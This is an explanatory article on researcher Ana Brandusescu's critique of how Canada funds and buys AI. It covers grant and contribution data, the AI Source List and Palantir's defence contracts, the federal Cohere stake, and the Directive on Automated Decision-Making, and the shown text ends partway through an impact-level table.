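# Ana Brandusescu's critique of public AI funding and procurement in Canada

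## Ana Brandusescu and how Canada funds and buys AI

Ana Brandusescu is a researcher at McGill University in Montreal who studies how Canadian governments fund, buy and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Her central claim is that public money is building Canada's AI industry, while the public has little say in how governments spend it and little power to hold the recipients to account. She made this claim most fully in a March 2021 report, *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Funding in Canada: Public Investments, Private Interests*. She has since extended it to legislation and to privatization, by which she means the growing dependence of public functions and policy on private AI companies.

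Governments subsidise many industries, but Brandusescu argued that a government-backed AI project is more likely to affect people's lives directly than, for example, a subsidised factory, because the technology can invade their privacy or produce biased results that hurt them (Hemmadi, 2021, *Federal funding for Canada’s big AI push flows to small group*). She wanted companies with significant public funding to publish annual reports or quarterly budgets, with allowance for trade secrets. "We as the public are supporting you through taxes," she said. Her argument applies more clearly to some recipients than others. Software that sorts job applicants or immigration files plainly affects people. Two of the largest recipients in her data work on supply chains and antibody discovery, and the case for scrutinising them more closely rests more on the size of the payment than on the technology.

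### From open data to public money

Brandusescu has a bachelor's degree in geography and economics from Simon Fraser University in British Columbia and a master's in geography from McGill University, according to the McGill geography department's page, *Ana Brandusescu*. Before she turned to AI, she worked on open data, the practice of publishing government records in a form that anyone can download and reuse. At the World Wide Web Foundation, a non-profit that campaigned for an open web, she led research on the Open Data Barometer, which compared governments' performance on open data. According to OpenNorth, a Montreal non-profit that made her a fellow in 2019, she also worked on open contracting, the effort to make governments publish what they buy and from whom.

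From 2019 to 2021 she was McConnell Professor of Practice at McGill's Centre for Interdisciplinary Research on Montreal. She came to the post asking how people can take part in decisions that depend on technology they cannot inspect, and she approached the question through financial flows. The centre's profile, McGill University's *Ana Brandusescu*, describes access to these flows as "a gateway to understanding decisions made behind closed doors". In a statement of aims for a feminist network on algorithms, A+ Alliance's *Ana Brandusescu*, she proposed to study public financial flows, procurement and corporate transparency together. This follows directly from her earlier work, since a government committed to open data has to disclose whom it pays, even though companies seldom open their software to outsiders.

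Brandusescu searched federal spending records for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning", "deep learning" and "ADM" (automated decision-making), removed duplicates and combined the remaining records into datasets that others could check. Between March and June 2020 she also interviewed 53 people in government, industry, law, universities and non-profits. The interviews added information missing from the spending records, such as how officials and companies understood the rules.

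In January 2021, Brandusescu began a two-year term as a civil society member of Canada's Multi-Stakeholder Forum on Open Government. She has also testified to parliamentary committees on facial recognition and on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the federal AI bill that failed in January 2025. Her doctoral research, under the McGill geographer Renée Sieber, is about political power and privatization in the governance of AI. She and Sieber also lead AI for the Rest of Us, a project on public participation. From October 2024 to April 2025, she was a Balsillie Scholar at the Balsillie School, an international affairs school in Ontario. According to the school's *Ana Brandusescu*, she planned to study, among other things, how privatization appears in government use of chatbots.

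McGill's undated departmental page lists her as a doctoral student. McGill University's *McGill Geographers Weigh In on Canada’s AI Task Force* (2025) reports that she and Sieber criticised a new federal task force as too focused on industry.

### Grants, contributions and contracts

Federal money reaches AI organisations by three main routes, which differ in how much control the government keeps. The definitions below follow Brandusescu's *Politique et financement de l’intelligence artificielle au Canada* (2021), the French edition of her report. All sums are in Canadian dollars.

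A grant gives the recipient the most freedom. An organisation has to meet a programme's criteria to receive one, but the government then attaches no performance conditions to the money. The nearest example in the report is the $93.5 million that Université de Montréal received in 2016 for work on data science. It came from the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, through which three federal research agencies support universities.

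A contribution carries performance conditions, and the government can audit how the recipient used the money. Scale AI, a Montreal-based supercluster, received a contribution of about $230 million for 2018 to 2023. A supercluster is a federally funded consortium of companies, universities and non-profits that co-finances industrial projects. Scale AI's projects apply AI to supply chains.

The government uses contracts to buy goods or services. In 2019 the Department of National Defence awarded a $997,434 contract to the Canadian arm of Palantir, an American data-analytics company.

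The distinction between grants and contributions is less clear in practice. Brandusescu's table of the largest contributions includes $28.1 million to Université de Montréal for a deep-learning project, paid by a federal health research agency that usually awards research grants. Her totals for grants and contributions are therefore a rough guide to how much of the money came with conditions.

Those conditions also complicate her claim about accountability. Most of the federal AI funding she found took the form of contributions, so the government could formally check what recipients did. But the public could not easily see whether it did so, and performance conditions do not have to cover harm to people. When Hemmadi asked the department that gives the largest AI contributions whether its funding included ethical requirements, its spokesperson did not answer directly, but pointed to an advisory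 council and to Canada's part in an international partnership on AI.

Some public money fits none of the three routes. In 2017 the Business Development Bank of Canada, a federal lender and investor, joined Intel, Microsoft and others in a $137.5 million financing of the Montreal startup Element AI. Brandusescu could not find out how much each investor contributed. In December 2024 the government announced $240 million for Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. In *Challenging Privatization in Governance by AI* (2025), Brandusescu argues that such investments should come with conditions and objects that the government sets no limits on the partnerships a supported company may form. Investment of this kind may grow. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a simulation of how adults would judge Canada's current AI strategy, the strategy includes a $500 million fund that may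 take equity stakes in Canadian technology companies.

The Canadian government's open-data portal lets anyone search or download records of grants and contributions, as well as contracts of $10,000 or more. Brandusescu found that searching for contracts by company name gave a different number of contracts and different column headings than downloading the whole contracts file, so she relied on the full file. No database covers funding announcements, which are promises that may later become grants, contributions or contracts, so she collected those by hand from departmental websites, the technology press and blogs.

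A keyword search for AI can miss the Palantir contract, which turns up only in a search for the company's name. National Defence recorded it under information technology and telecommunications consulting, with no mention of AI, although the government had listed Palantir elsewhere as a supplier of AI solutions. The federal AI Register, a newer record, lists AI systems in government rather than contracts. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the register, found that it revealed a reliance on tools developed outside government.

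### Which federal bodies do what

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) is the federal department that promotes industry. Research agencies make many more AI awards, but ISED makes the largest. It also coordinates the superclusters, the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy and the government's Advisory Council on AI, whose co-chairs at the time of the 2021 report came from the Royal Bank of Canada and Mila, Montreal's AI research institute. In December 2018, ISED organised a G7 conference on AI, which Element AI hosted. In June 2020, the department gave Element AI a $20 million contribution. Brandusescu asks how far private interests shape public policy because a small set of organisations received the money, advised the government and hosted the discussion, though this sequence does not prove favouritism. ISED's role in AI has grown since then, and the department puts recent investment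 in computing capacity under the Canadian Sovereign Compute Strategy at $1 billion.

The Treasury Board Secretariat sets the rules for how federal departments use AI, mainly through the Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that scores a system's risk. Public Services and Procurement Canada manages purchasing across government and created the AI Source List of pre-qualified suppliers with the Secretariat.

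This division of labour matters to her argument because it lets a company take a large contribution from ISED, sell only to private customers and never come under the Secretariat's rules, which govern what departments do. *Bureaucratic Silences* describes the same split in 2026, with separate oversight for AI in the public and private sectors.

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a federally supported non-profit in Toronto that has run the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy since 2017. Elissa Strome, who answered questions about the strategy when Brandusescu's report came out, was still its executive director in September 2026, according to Be Giant's *An AI expert on Canada’s tech independence*.

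### A strategy for research

CIFAR began to support AI research in 1983, long before the field was popular. *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* (Hemmadi, 2022) reports that once the research proved valuable, American companies hired professors and students away from Canada, and in 2013 Google bought a startup founded by the Toronto computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Universities and companies lobbied for help, and the federal budget of March 2017 gave CIFAR $125 million for the world's first national AI strategy.

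Most of that money was for people, including $86.5 million over five years that CIFAR set aside for research chairs, to attract scientists to Canada and keep them there. By January 2022 the strategy had helped universities pay for 109 chairs. CIFAR built the strategy around three institutes, each with a prominent scientist in its leading research role: Amii in Edmonton (Richard Sutton), the Vector Institute in Toronto (Hinton) and Mila in Montreal (Yoshua Bengio).

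Brandusescu therefore adds "research" to the strategy's name. The description is hard to dispute. David McFarlane, a former director of policy to the innovation minister, told Hemmadi that AI at the time "was largely academic". Some business executives agreed, but objected to the research focus for their own reasons. Louis Têtu, head of the Quebec software company Coveo, thought that foreign firms captured too much of the benefit and that research funding alone would not fix this. Garth Gibson of the Vector Institute replied that Canadian companies had not known what to do with the discoveries.

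Brandusescu objected that Canada had a plan for producing AI researchers but none for the government's own use of AI. It did have five guiding principles, the Directive and the impact assessment, but AI otherwise appeared only within a general plan for federal information technology, covering 2017 to 2021. She found no government strategy in the provinces or cities either. Rules for assessing a system do not cover which problems call for AI, what a department should build itself or when it should do without AI.

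Brandusescu's account of who paid for the national strategy is less reliable. Twice she writes that Facebook and the Royal Bank or its foundation helped to finance it, and she treats this as evidence of close ties between government, industry and universities. Elsewhere she writes that their gifts to CIFAR were separate from the strategy. The gifts she cites were also small compared with the strategy's $125 million. Facebook gave about $2.6 million over five years, and the RBC Foundation gave $1 million over three.

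The label was soon out of date. In April 2021, a month after her report, the federal budget set aside up to $443.8 million over ten years for a second phase, including $185 million for commercialization. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* lists commercialization and technical standards as pillars alongside talent and research. By November 2026, according to McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, the research chairs were part of a broader national strategy called AI for All. *Conditional Endorsement* lists faster procurement and deployment of AI in federal services, through an Office of Digital Transformation, as part of the national plan. Her finding that the government lacked a strategy for its own use of AI therefore describes Canada in 2021, but faster procurement does not meet her other demand,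 for more public control over what the government buys.

### Main works

- *AI Ecosystem in Canada* (2020), with Elissa Kayal: an open dataset of 710 organisations that research, fund, buy or work with AI.
- *Open Data Standards Design Behind Closed Doors?* (2020), with Michael Canares and Silvana Fumega: an essay on how open-data standards are made.
- *Situating Open Data* (2020), co-edited with Danny Lämmerhirt, Patrick Enaholo and Natalia Domagala: a book on open data in local settings.
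- *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Funding in Canada* (2021): her report on public AI funding and federal suppliers.
- *Weak Privacy, Weak Procurement* (2021), with Yuan Stevens: an essay on facial recognition in Canada.
- *Artificial Intelligence in the City* (2022), with Jess Reia: a work on civic engagement and public trust.
- *The Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Canada* (2024), with Blair Attard-Frost and Kelly Lyons: a review of 84 governance initiatives.
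- *Missed Opportunities in AI Regulation* (2025), with Renée Sieber: lessons from the failure of AIDA.
- *Challenging Privatization in Governance by AI* (2025): a policy paper on public investment, corporate partnerships and the influence of large technology companies.

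## Who receives public money for AI

Brandusescu counted 1,322 federal grants and contributions for AI between September 2007 and June 2020, worth $1.108 billion. For-profit organisations received 72% of the money, non-profits and charities 16%, and universities 13%. Contributions, which carry performance conditions, made up $1.02 billion of the total, and grants about $85 million.

Brandusescu argues from these figures that most of the money goes to companies, and that universities spend much of the rest on research and training that companies need. She adds that a few recipients and provinces get the largest sums, and that foreign companies then buy some of the firms that Canadians paid to build. She concludes that private interests have too much influence over Canada's AI economy, and through it over public policy.

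### What the search found and missed

A keyword search finds projects whose descriptions mention AI, but those projects can also include much else. CAE, a Montreal company that trains pilots, received $150 million to modernise its training platforms with big data, cloud computing, cybersecurity, virtual reality and AI, and the record does not show how much of that was for AI. Many of the people Brandusescu interviewed told her that applicants have a better chance of funding if they describe their projects as AI.

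The search also appears to have missed some of the largest research awards. Brandusescu's separate list of funding announcements includes $93.5 million for Université de Montréal and $84 million for McGill, both from 2016, and the 2017 federal budget gave CIFAR $125 million for the national strategy. All three are large enough to rank near the top of the contributions in her data, but none appears there. They cannot all be among the grants either, since those total only $85 million. If all three are missing and should be counted, the for-profit share falls from 72% to roughly 56%. The estimate is rough because the two university awards were only partly for AI.

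She also reports $1.2 billion in public investments announced for Quebec and describes them as additional to the federal money. However, both totals include at least $250 million of the same funding, with $230 million for Scale AI and $20 million for Element AI. The Quebec list also includes Element AI's 2017 financing of $137.5 million, part of which came from private investors.

The search found only 93 AI contracts, worth $15 million. The report also gives a total of $26.5 billion since 2002, but this covers everything the government bought from the companies on its AI Source List, whether or not it involved AI. IBM accounts for $12.3 billion of that total in the annex but $2.3 billion in the main text.

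Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada counted more than 800 AI startups in 2019, plus 195 laboratories, incubators and investor groups, but gave no further detail. Brandusescu and Elissa Kayal named the 710 organisations they found so that others could correct the list.

### Companies, universities and superclusters

The annex to Brandusescu's report lists the largest contributions. Grouped by recipient, they are:

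| Recipient | Amount (millions) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | $229.8 | Supercluster for AI in supply chains |
| AbCellera | $175.6 | COVID-19 antibodies and a production plant |
| Digital Technology Supercluster | $152.8 | Data projects in health, resources and manufacturing |
| CAE | $150.0 | Digital training platforms |
| North | $48.0 (probably $24.0) | Smart glasses |
| University of Toronto | $35.0 | Support for startups and for industry's use of AI |
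| Université de Montréal | $28.1 | Deep learning and optimisation |
| Element AI | $20.0 | AI tools for business decisions |
| MindBridge Analytics | $14.5 | Auditing software |
| University of British Columbia | $8.0 | Robotic discovery of energy materials |

The 72% figure depends heavily on how Brandusescu classified Scale AI. Its $229.8 million is more than her totals for non-profits ($174 million) and academia ($139.2 million), so she must have counted it as for-profit. If Scale AI is legally a non-profit, the for-profit share of her total falls to 51%. Adding the three missing research awards as well lowers it to 40%. She probably counted the Digital Technology Supercluster as a non-profit, because counting it as for-profit too would leave only about $4 million for all companies outside the table combined.

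Her conclusion can still be defended, because superclusters pass their money on. According to ISED's evaluation of the national strategy's second phase, companies made up 63% of the participants in the cluster projects that the strategy funded, and universities and research institutions made up 12%. ISED counted participants rather than dollars, and the projects came after her data. Still, companies probably benefit most once the superclusters' spending is included, even if they directly received less than 72%.

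Hemmadi pointed out that paying companies fits the government's goal of growing the economy and creating jobs, so it is not necessarily a fault. Brandusescu's main objection is that the public gets too little information and influence in return, and this would apply whether the figure was 51% or 72%.

Her claim about universities is harder to test. She describes them as intermediaries that do research for companies and train their future staff. The University of Toronto's two awards fit this description. One paid for research to improve Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for startups, and the other for helping industry adopt AI. Together they make up a quarter of the academic money in her data. The University of British Columbia's materials project fits less well. Graduates can also work in hospitals or government. She does not measure how much companies use university research. When ISED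 surveyed the researchers who hold chairs under the strategy, 83% said their involvement with CIFAR had helped them collaborate with other academics, and about half said it had helped them collaborate with private companies.

Jason Edward Lewis, a digital media scholar at Concordia University, asked Brandusescu why public agencies still fund AI research that does not critically examine cultural bias. She wanted more money for social science. In response, CIFAR's Elissa Strome told Hemmadi that CIFAR had a dedicated programme on AI and society. ISED later counted 14 to 25 projects a year on the social implications of AI at the three national institutes, against a target of two. The low target suggests that this work was never a large part of the plan.

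### How concentrated the money is

Many organisations received money, but a few very large payments account for most of it. Four ISED contributions, to Scale AI, AbCellera, the Digital Technology Supercluster and CAE, make up 64% of the $1.108 billion. The ten recipients in the table received 78%. The other awards, about 1,300 of them, average less than $200,000 each.

These payments also explain most of the split between provinces. Quebec received 43% of the money, British Columbia 33% and Ontario 18%. AbCellera and the Digital Technology Supercluster received about 91% of British Columbia's share, and four recipients received about 91% of Quebec's. AbCellera's award was an emergency measure against COVID-19, so it is weak evidence of how the government normally chooses AI projects.

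The three northern territories received nothing. Their share by population would have been $3.6 million, though Brandusescu accepts that the make-up of their economies counts against their receiving that much. Strome defended the pattern by saying that Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto already had a long history of AI research. Brandusescu agreed that those cities had the relationships and people, but told Hemmadi that funding on this basis could repeat existing inequalities.

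She also thought that spreading the money more widely would leave other companies to flourish if a foreign firm bought one. But smaller awards may not be enough for a company that needs expensive computing or a factory. She did not think small companies were safer, however. Her example was AggregateIQ, a British Columbia firm that received federal money and, she wrote, helped Cambridge Analytica interfere in Nigeria's 2007 election. This cannot be right, because AggregateIQ did not exist until 2013.

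### North and Element AI

Google bought North, a smart-glasses company in Kitchener, Ontario, in June 2020. Brandusescu puts North's federal support at $20 million in the text and $48 million in an infographic, and lists two entries of $24 million in the annex. Hemmadi reported $24 million. The two annex entries describe much the same product, and the second has the same dates as Element AI's contribution. A copying error seems likely, so $24 million is the safer figure.

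Brandusescu argued that the government had, in effect, subsidised Google's research. But Hemmadi reported that governments recouped their funding from both North and Element AI. If they did, the support worked more like a loan than a gift. Taxpayers still carried the risk while North's product was unproven, and Google ended up with the company.

In November 2020 the American software company ServiceNow agreed to buy Element AI for a reported $230 million. According to Brandusescu, the federal government got back its $20 million contribution, the Quebec government received $15.2 million, and the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec, which manages public pensions, received about $46 million. She cites a *Globe and Mail* report that the two Quebec investors received roughly what they had put into the first part of a 2019 financing, so they made little or no profit. The founders lost most of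 the value of their shares. It is unclear how much the Business Development Bank recovered from its earlier investment.

The government was a far better funder than customer. Against its $20 million contribution, Element AI had only $186,555 in federal contracts.

Brandusescu suggested that ServiceNow wanted Element AI's staff rather than its products, because ServiceNow had warned that it might not use the technology or keep key employees. That is weak evidence, since companies routinely publish such warnings when they announce a purchase. Her wider concern has better support, since ISED acknowledges that many Canadian AI firms sell their intellectual property or move abroad, and that American companies are the main buyers of that property. *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) gives the chip companies Taalas and Tenstorrent as recent examples of firms that foreign buyers acquired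 or that moved to the United States.

Repayment protects the budget but does not keep a company in Canada. The government can keep it there only by placing a condition on the sale or having a say as an owner.

### Cohere and the case for conditions

In her 2025 paper on privatization, Brandusescu argued that a foreign company could take over Cohere, as had happened with North and Element AI. She thought the $240 million the government announced for Cohere in December 2024 came with too little protection against this.

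Her second objection was to the lack of limits on Cohere's partners. In the same month, *TechCrunch* reported that Palantir's customers could use Cohere's models through Palantir's software. Brandusescu links Palantir to human rights abuses. She does not oppose every partnership with a private firm, but she wants ethical safeguards and independent oversight. She argues that partnerships create technical dependence and can lead to the privatization of public assets. She does not show that federal money paid for the work with Palantir, but her objection does not depend on that.

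Brandusescu wanted clear criteria for investment, and she wanted public authorities to keep the power to decide who gets support. She also drew on a 2024 review of 84 governance initiatives, in which she, Attard-Frost and Lyons called on governments to give their initiatives "precise strategic goals, success measures, and performance targets".

On October 29, 2026, the federal government committed up to $1.6 billion to buy shares in Cohere, alongside Nvidia, the telecommunications company Bell and the German retailer Schwarz Group. Foreign buyers have not taken over the company. The federal commitment is larger than all the grants and contributions that Brandusescu found for 2007 to 2020, before adjusting for inflation. Scott (2026), in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, called it probably the largest federal equity investment ever in one private technology company.

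The investment has conditions, which the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) sets out. Cohere must:

- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- commit at least $1.7 billion to computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters
- invest in Canadian research partnerships and create openings for students and graduates
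- keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The government will pay in stages and require regular progress reports, which meets much of Brandusescu's demand, particularly for measurable targets. None of the five commitments limits whom Cohere may work with, so her objection about Palantir still stands. The protection against a takeover is also incomplete, because a foreign owner could buy Cohere and keep its headquarters in Toronto. According to Scott, venture capital investors were still asking what milestones Cohere had to reach and what control the government would have.

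That control may be small. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, puts Cohere's value at $36 billion. If that is in Canadian dollars and includes the new money, the full $1.6 billion would buy a little over 4% of the company. A shareholder with a stake that small cannot block a sale unless the agreement gives it special rights.

The investment also gives the government a financial interest in Cohere's success. Soltys quotes Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a policy group with roots in the technology industry, who said that the government was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the same companies. Brandusescu warned in 2021 about a related problem, the revolving door of people moving between government and industry. In November 2026, MPs questioned Patrick Pichette, the government's digital transformation chief, about his former seat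 on Cohere's board. McIntyre (2026) reports in *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* that Pichette had once urged the government to declare Cohere a national champion. He told MPs that he left the board when he took the government job and would stay out of decisions about the company. His move from Cohere's board to government fits Brandusescu's warning, but it is not evidence that he influenced the investment.

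### Growth and jobs

Brandusescu opposed the 2025 investments partly because, she wrote, generative AI systems such as chatbots "have not produced measurable economic growth". She cited *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a study by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. The study deals with workers and jobs, so it cannot establish whether AI has raised output.

Economic growth from AI would also have been hard to detect in Canada at the time. According to ISED, only 4.7% of Canadian firms had adopted AI as of 2024, too few for even a large benefit to each firm to show clearly in national statistics. Cohere says that its number of customers has since grown twentyfold in a year, to 300. This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't measure economic growth, and her claim remains neither confirmed nor refuted for 2026.

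The same study is in tension with her claim elsewhere in the paper that there is "substantial evidence of labour displacement". She writes that Meta, Tesla, X and Google laid off thousands of people because of automation and generative AI, but her source is a running list of technology layoffs, which cannot by itself show why the companies cut jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard found small effects on the labour market and wrote that their results "challenge narratives of imminent labour market transformation". Large cuts at a few technology companies could coexist with small effects across a whole workforce, but Brandusescu does not make that argument and uses the study only against the industry's promises. Both sources predate the much more capable systems of 2026, so neither is a good guide to jobs now.

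### The government's case and AI for All

The government has defended its AI spending mainly by pointing to jobs and talent. It expected the Scale AI supercluster to add $16.5 billion to the economy and create 16,000 jobs over ten years. (Brandusescu's introduction has 66,000 jobs and $66 billion, but the government announcement she cites for this has 16,000 in its title.)

The evidence on talent is fairly strong. The national strategy supported 129 research chairs in 2023–24. Of the chairs ISED surveyed, 61% had considered a post abroad, and 42% said their research would not have taken place without CIFAR's money. Even so, Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022, according to a ranking that ISED cites.

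For companies, the evidence is more mixed. The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy* reported that Canadian AI companies raised US$2 billion in 2021 up to mid-November, four times the total for 2017. But 2021 was a boom year for technology investment everywhere, so the strategy can explain only part of the increase. In ISED's evaluation, 88% of the organisations in cluster projects said the money met a need they could not have funded elsewhere. They had an interest in saying so, and ISED did not compare them with similar firms that received nothing. The evaluation provides reasonable evidence that the money was useful, but it does not show that the public got good value. ISED also did not set out to answer Brandusescu's question about who decides.

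The current strategy, AI for All (June 2026), moves federal support further towards ownership. Scott reports that it confirmed the government's plan to take stakes in promising AI firms, and the Cohere investment is three times the size of the fund for such stakes. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, has said more of these investments will follow. François-Philippe Champagne also foresees a larger role for the state in creating domestic "champions" (Nichols, 2026, *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*).

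The government is also paying for computing. The 2025 budget added $925.6 million over five years for AI infrastructure for Canadian companies and research organisations to use, according to Mondaq's *Canada’s AI efforts in 2025*. Shared computing could spread the benefits more widely than a stake in one company, depending on who gets access and at what price.

This spending partly answers Brandusescu's objections, because taxpayers will share in the gains if Cohere succeeds, which they did not do with North or Element AI. Canadian ownership also addresses a concern raised in the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Alternative Federal Budget 2026*, that American companies own most AI systems and have an incentive to concentrate wealth and control. But the spending makes public funding more concentrated, with more money for one company than her data shows for the whole country over thirteen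 years.

The public's access to information has not kept up with the amount of funding. The government has promised regular reporting on Cohere's commitments, but it did not promise in its announcement to publish the reports. Unpublished's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* points out that the strategy does not legally require the government to disclose the audits, evaluations or decisions in its safety investigations. If officials investigated Cohere, they could keep the findings private while the government owned shares in the company.

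## How the government chooses AI suppliers and assesses AI systems

A company that wants to sell AI to the federal government can apply to join the AI Source List, which is meant to speed up purchasing. Brandusescu objects that companies linked to human rights abuses can qualify. She also thinks the government's main tool for assessing AI systems, the algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), does too little to protect the public.

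### How the AI Source List works

The process has four steps:

1. The procurement department publishes an invitation to qualify, as it first did in September 2018.
2. A company applies. In the first round it had to give examples of successful projects, set out its staff's qualifications and experience, and describe how it addressed ethics when delivering AI.
3. Each company that qualifies goes into one of three bands, which cap the value of its work at $1 million, $4 million or $37.5 million before tax.
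4. A department that needs an AI system holds a competition among the qualified companies and sets its own requirements.

Hemmadi (2019) reports in *Controversial data-mining firm Palantir signs million-dollar deal with defence department* that all three criteria in the second step were mandatory. Seventy-four companies qualified at first. The government awarded the first contract through the list in July 2019. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Artificial intelligence source list* names Health Canada, Transport Canada and the immigration department among the list's users. By October 2026, the Government of Canada's *List of interested Artificial Intelligence (AI) suppliers* had 246 entries.

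The government is still adding suppliers. Under CanadaBuys' 2026 notice, *Invitation to Qualify to Artificial Intelligence Source List*, companies must again meet every mandatory criterion and then compete with other qualified firms for each contract. The notice's closing date of September 30, 2026 applies only to its publication, and applications have a separate deadline.

### How Palantir qualified

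Palantir was on the first list, in January 2019. That May, the American advocacy group Mijente released documents which, it said, showed that Palantir's software had helped US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) make 443 arrests in 2017, in an operation aimed at the relatives of children who had crossed the border alone. Palantir denied that ICE used its technology in this way. Brandusescu quotes the director of Amnesty International's Silicon Valley Initiative, who called Palantir's ethical commitments "deeply ironic" given its work with ICE.

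Officials could not have considered Mijente's documents, which came out after Palantir had qualified, but they knew about the company's work for American police and immigration authorities. Hemmadi (2019) reports in *Ottawa’s AI ethics test didn’t consider Palantir’s controversial work* that an unnamed source called this work a "big point of discussion" among them. Palantir's 52-page application apparently left it out, and federal rules required officials to judge a company only on what it had submitted. Officials checked whether a company had answered the ethics questions but did not test its claims. For example, if a company said it had an ethics committee, they did not ask whether the committee was effective.

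The procurement department had given a different account five months earlier, when a spokesperson said the department had considered factors such as Palantir's work with US security agencies. Perhaps officials discussed that work but could not count it in their evaluation.

The rule against outside information reasonably stops officials from marking a bidder down because of rumours or irrelevant facts. But the government could have kept the rule and still required applicants to disclose and defend their most contested projects. Daniel Munro of the University of Toronto, who read Palantir's application, wanted the company to do this. He also faulted the criteria for focusing on effectiveness and bias rather than on whether a company should have used AI for a project at all.

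### Palantir's defence contracts

Palantir has won much more federal work than was public when Brandusescu wrote her 2021 report. Three of its contracts with the Department of National Defence are:

| Signed | Value | Purpose | How the department chose Palantir |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | $997,434 | One-year test of Gotham, Palantir's data-analysis software, for the special forces | No competition |
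| March 2020 | $14.4 million, later $44.4 million | Full use of Gotham by the special forces | No competition |
| June 2025 | $3.7 million | Subscription to a data platform | Order under an existing supply arrangement |

The 2020 contract began on the day the test ended. It became public in September 2025, when the government answered an MP's question, as Hemmadi (2025) reported in *The Defence Department had a $14M contract with Palantir*. By then, the department had raised the contract's value well above the $14.4 million it disclosed. The Deep Dive's *Canada Spent $46.8 Million on Secret Palantir Contract for Special Forces* reports 12 amendments over five years, based on records that the Investigative Journalism Foundation obtained. The department spent $46.8 million, more than even the contract's amended value.

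National Defence justified the lack of competition by saying that only Palantir could meet the key requirement. Federal records list that requirement as the "Palantir Intelligence Processing Tool", which by definition only Palantir could supply. The department's better reason was that few companies made such software and that Canada's allies used Palantir's. That might justify the first purchase, but it is a weak reason to triple the contract's value over five years without checking whether a competitor had caught up.

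The department has also given conflicting reasons for its secrecy. In 2025 it cited an error on the government's contracts website. But the records carried the label "not for public disclosure", and in 2026 a spokesperson cited national security. The government had also left the 2019 contract out of an earlier disclosure, according to a comment in the Government of Canada's *Contract Details*. In July 2026 it admitted also omitting a deal for Palantir software at $7.4 million a year (Vescera and Clarke, 2026, *Defence department to buy Palantir software for $7.4 million each year*). National security can justify withholding what the software does, but the government has published Palantir's name and the value of the 2019 contract without apparent harm.

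There is no evidence that any of these contracts came through the AI Source List. The 2019 contract predates the first award from the list, and the department did not hold a competition for the 2020 contract. The 2025 contract is less certain because it came from a supply arrangement, which sets terms in advance for later orders, and Ballingall, who reported on it for the *Toronto Star*, does not say which one. Palantir has at least two that could fit, one for data-analysis software (CanadaBuys' *Accelerating Backlog Resolution with Intelligent Automation and Augmentation*) and one for computer services (CanadaBuys' *TBIPS SA*).

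These arrangements may explain a disputed statement in the Senate. In June 2026 Senator Yonah Martin asked why National Defence had reportedly understated the cost of a Palantir contract by about $30 million. Pierre Moreau, the government's representative, replied that the contract followed "an open and competitive bidding process" (Senate of Canada's *Question Period*, 2026). The $30 million gap matches the value of the 2020 contract, which was awarded without competition. Moreau may have confused that contract with the 2025 order, since Palantir competed for its supply arrangements.

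The defence minister, David McGuinty, called the 2025 contract "a legitimate procurement" with a Canadian subsidiary. Critics worry that a 2018 US law could compel the subsidiary's American parent to hand over data to the US government. National Defence says Gotham ran only on closed, classified networks and that Palantir had no access to the information. If so, the immediate risk to the data is small, but the special forces still depend on a foreign supplier.

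Palantir also fits Brandusescu's warning about the revolving door between government and industry. In 2019 it hired David MacNaughton, Canada's departing ambassador to Washington, to run its Canadian business. The federal ethics commissioner found in September 2020 that MacNaughton had broken conflict-of-interest rules by offering Palantir's services to senior officials during the pandemic.

### Why the contract totals mislead

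Brandusescu's search found $15 million in AI contracts, which greatly understates federal AI spending. The search missed Palantir's 2019 contract because of how National Defence filed it. It also could not find the 2020 contract, which alone would have nearly doubled her total.

Brandusescu's $26.5 billion total for purchases from Source List companies is far too high as a measure of AI spending, because it includes things like laptops and audits. If the lower of her two figures for IBM is correct, the total could fall to $16.5 billion.

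Contract amendments might explain some of the excess. When departments amend a contract, they can publish a new record that includes the contract's full value again. If National Defence had published Palantir's 2020 contract and its 12 amendments this way, adding up the records would give more than $200 million for a contract worth $44.4 million. It is unclear whether Brandusescu's method for removing duplicates would catch this.

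*Federal government spent more than $800-million on AI contracts* (Karadeglija, 2026) gives a newer, more useful figure, which covers contracts and licences over three years. It may still leave out secret purchases, which came to $5.4 billion across all kinds of goods and services in 2025–26 (Clarke, 2026, *Feds signed $5.4 billion in secret procurement contracts last year*). Brandusescu was right that the public cannot easily trace the spending, and this problem also affects her own totals.

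### The Directive and the impact assessment

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies when a federal department uses software to make an administrative decision, or to help an official make one, such as a decision about benefits or visas. It took effect in 2019 and covers systems that departments built or bought after April 1, 2020, except national security systems. A 2023 revision extended it to decisions about government employees and added requirements to test for bias and publish expert reviews.

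Before using a system, the department must complete the AIA and publish the results. The questionnaire has two parts. Answers about risk, such as whether a decision's effects are reversible, add up to a risk score. Answers about precautions, such as consultation and checks on data quality, add up to a mitigation score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the department can take 15% off the risk score. The result, as a share of the maximum risk score, sets the impact level. The main requirements under the 2023 revision were:

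| Level | Score | Who makes the final decision | Expert review | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Software may | None | None |
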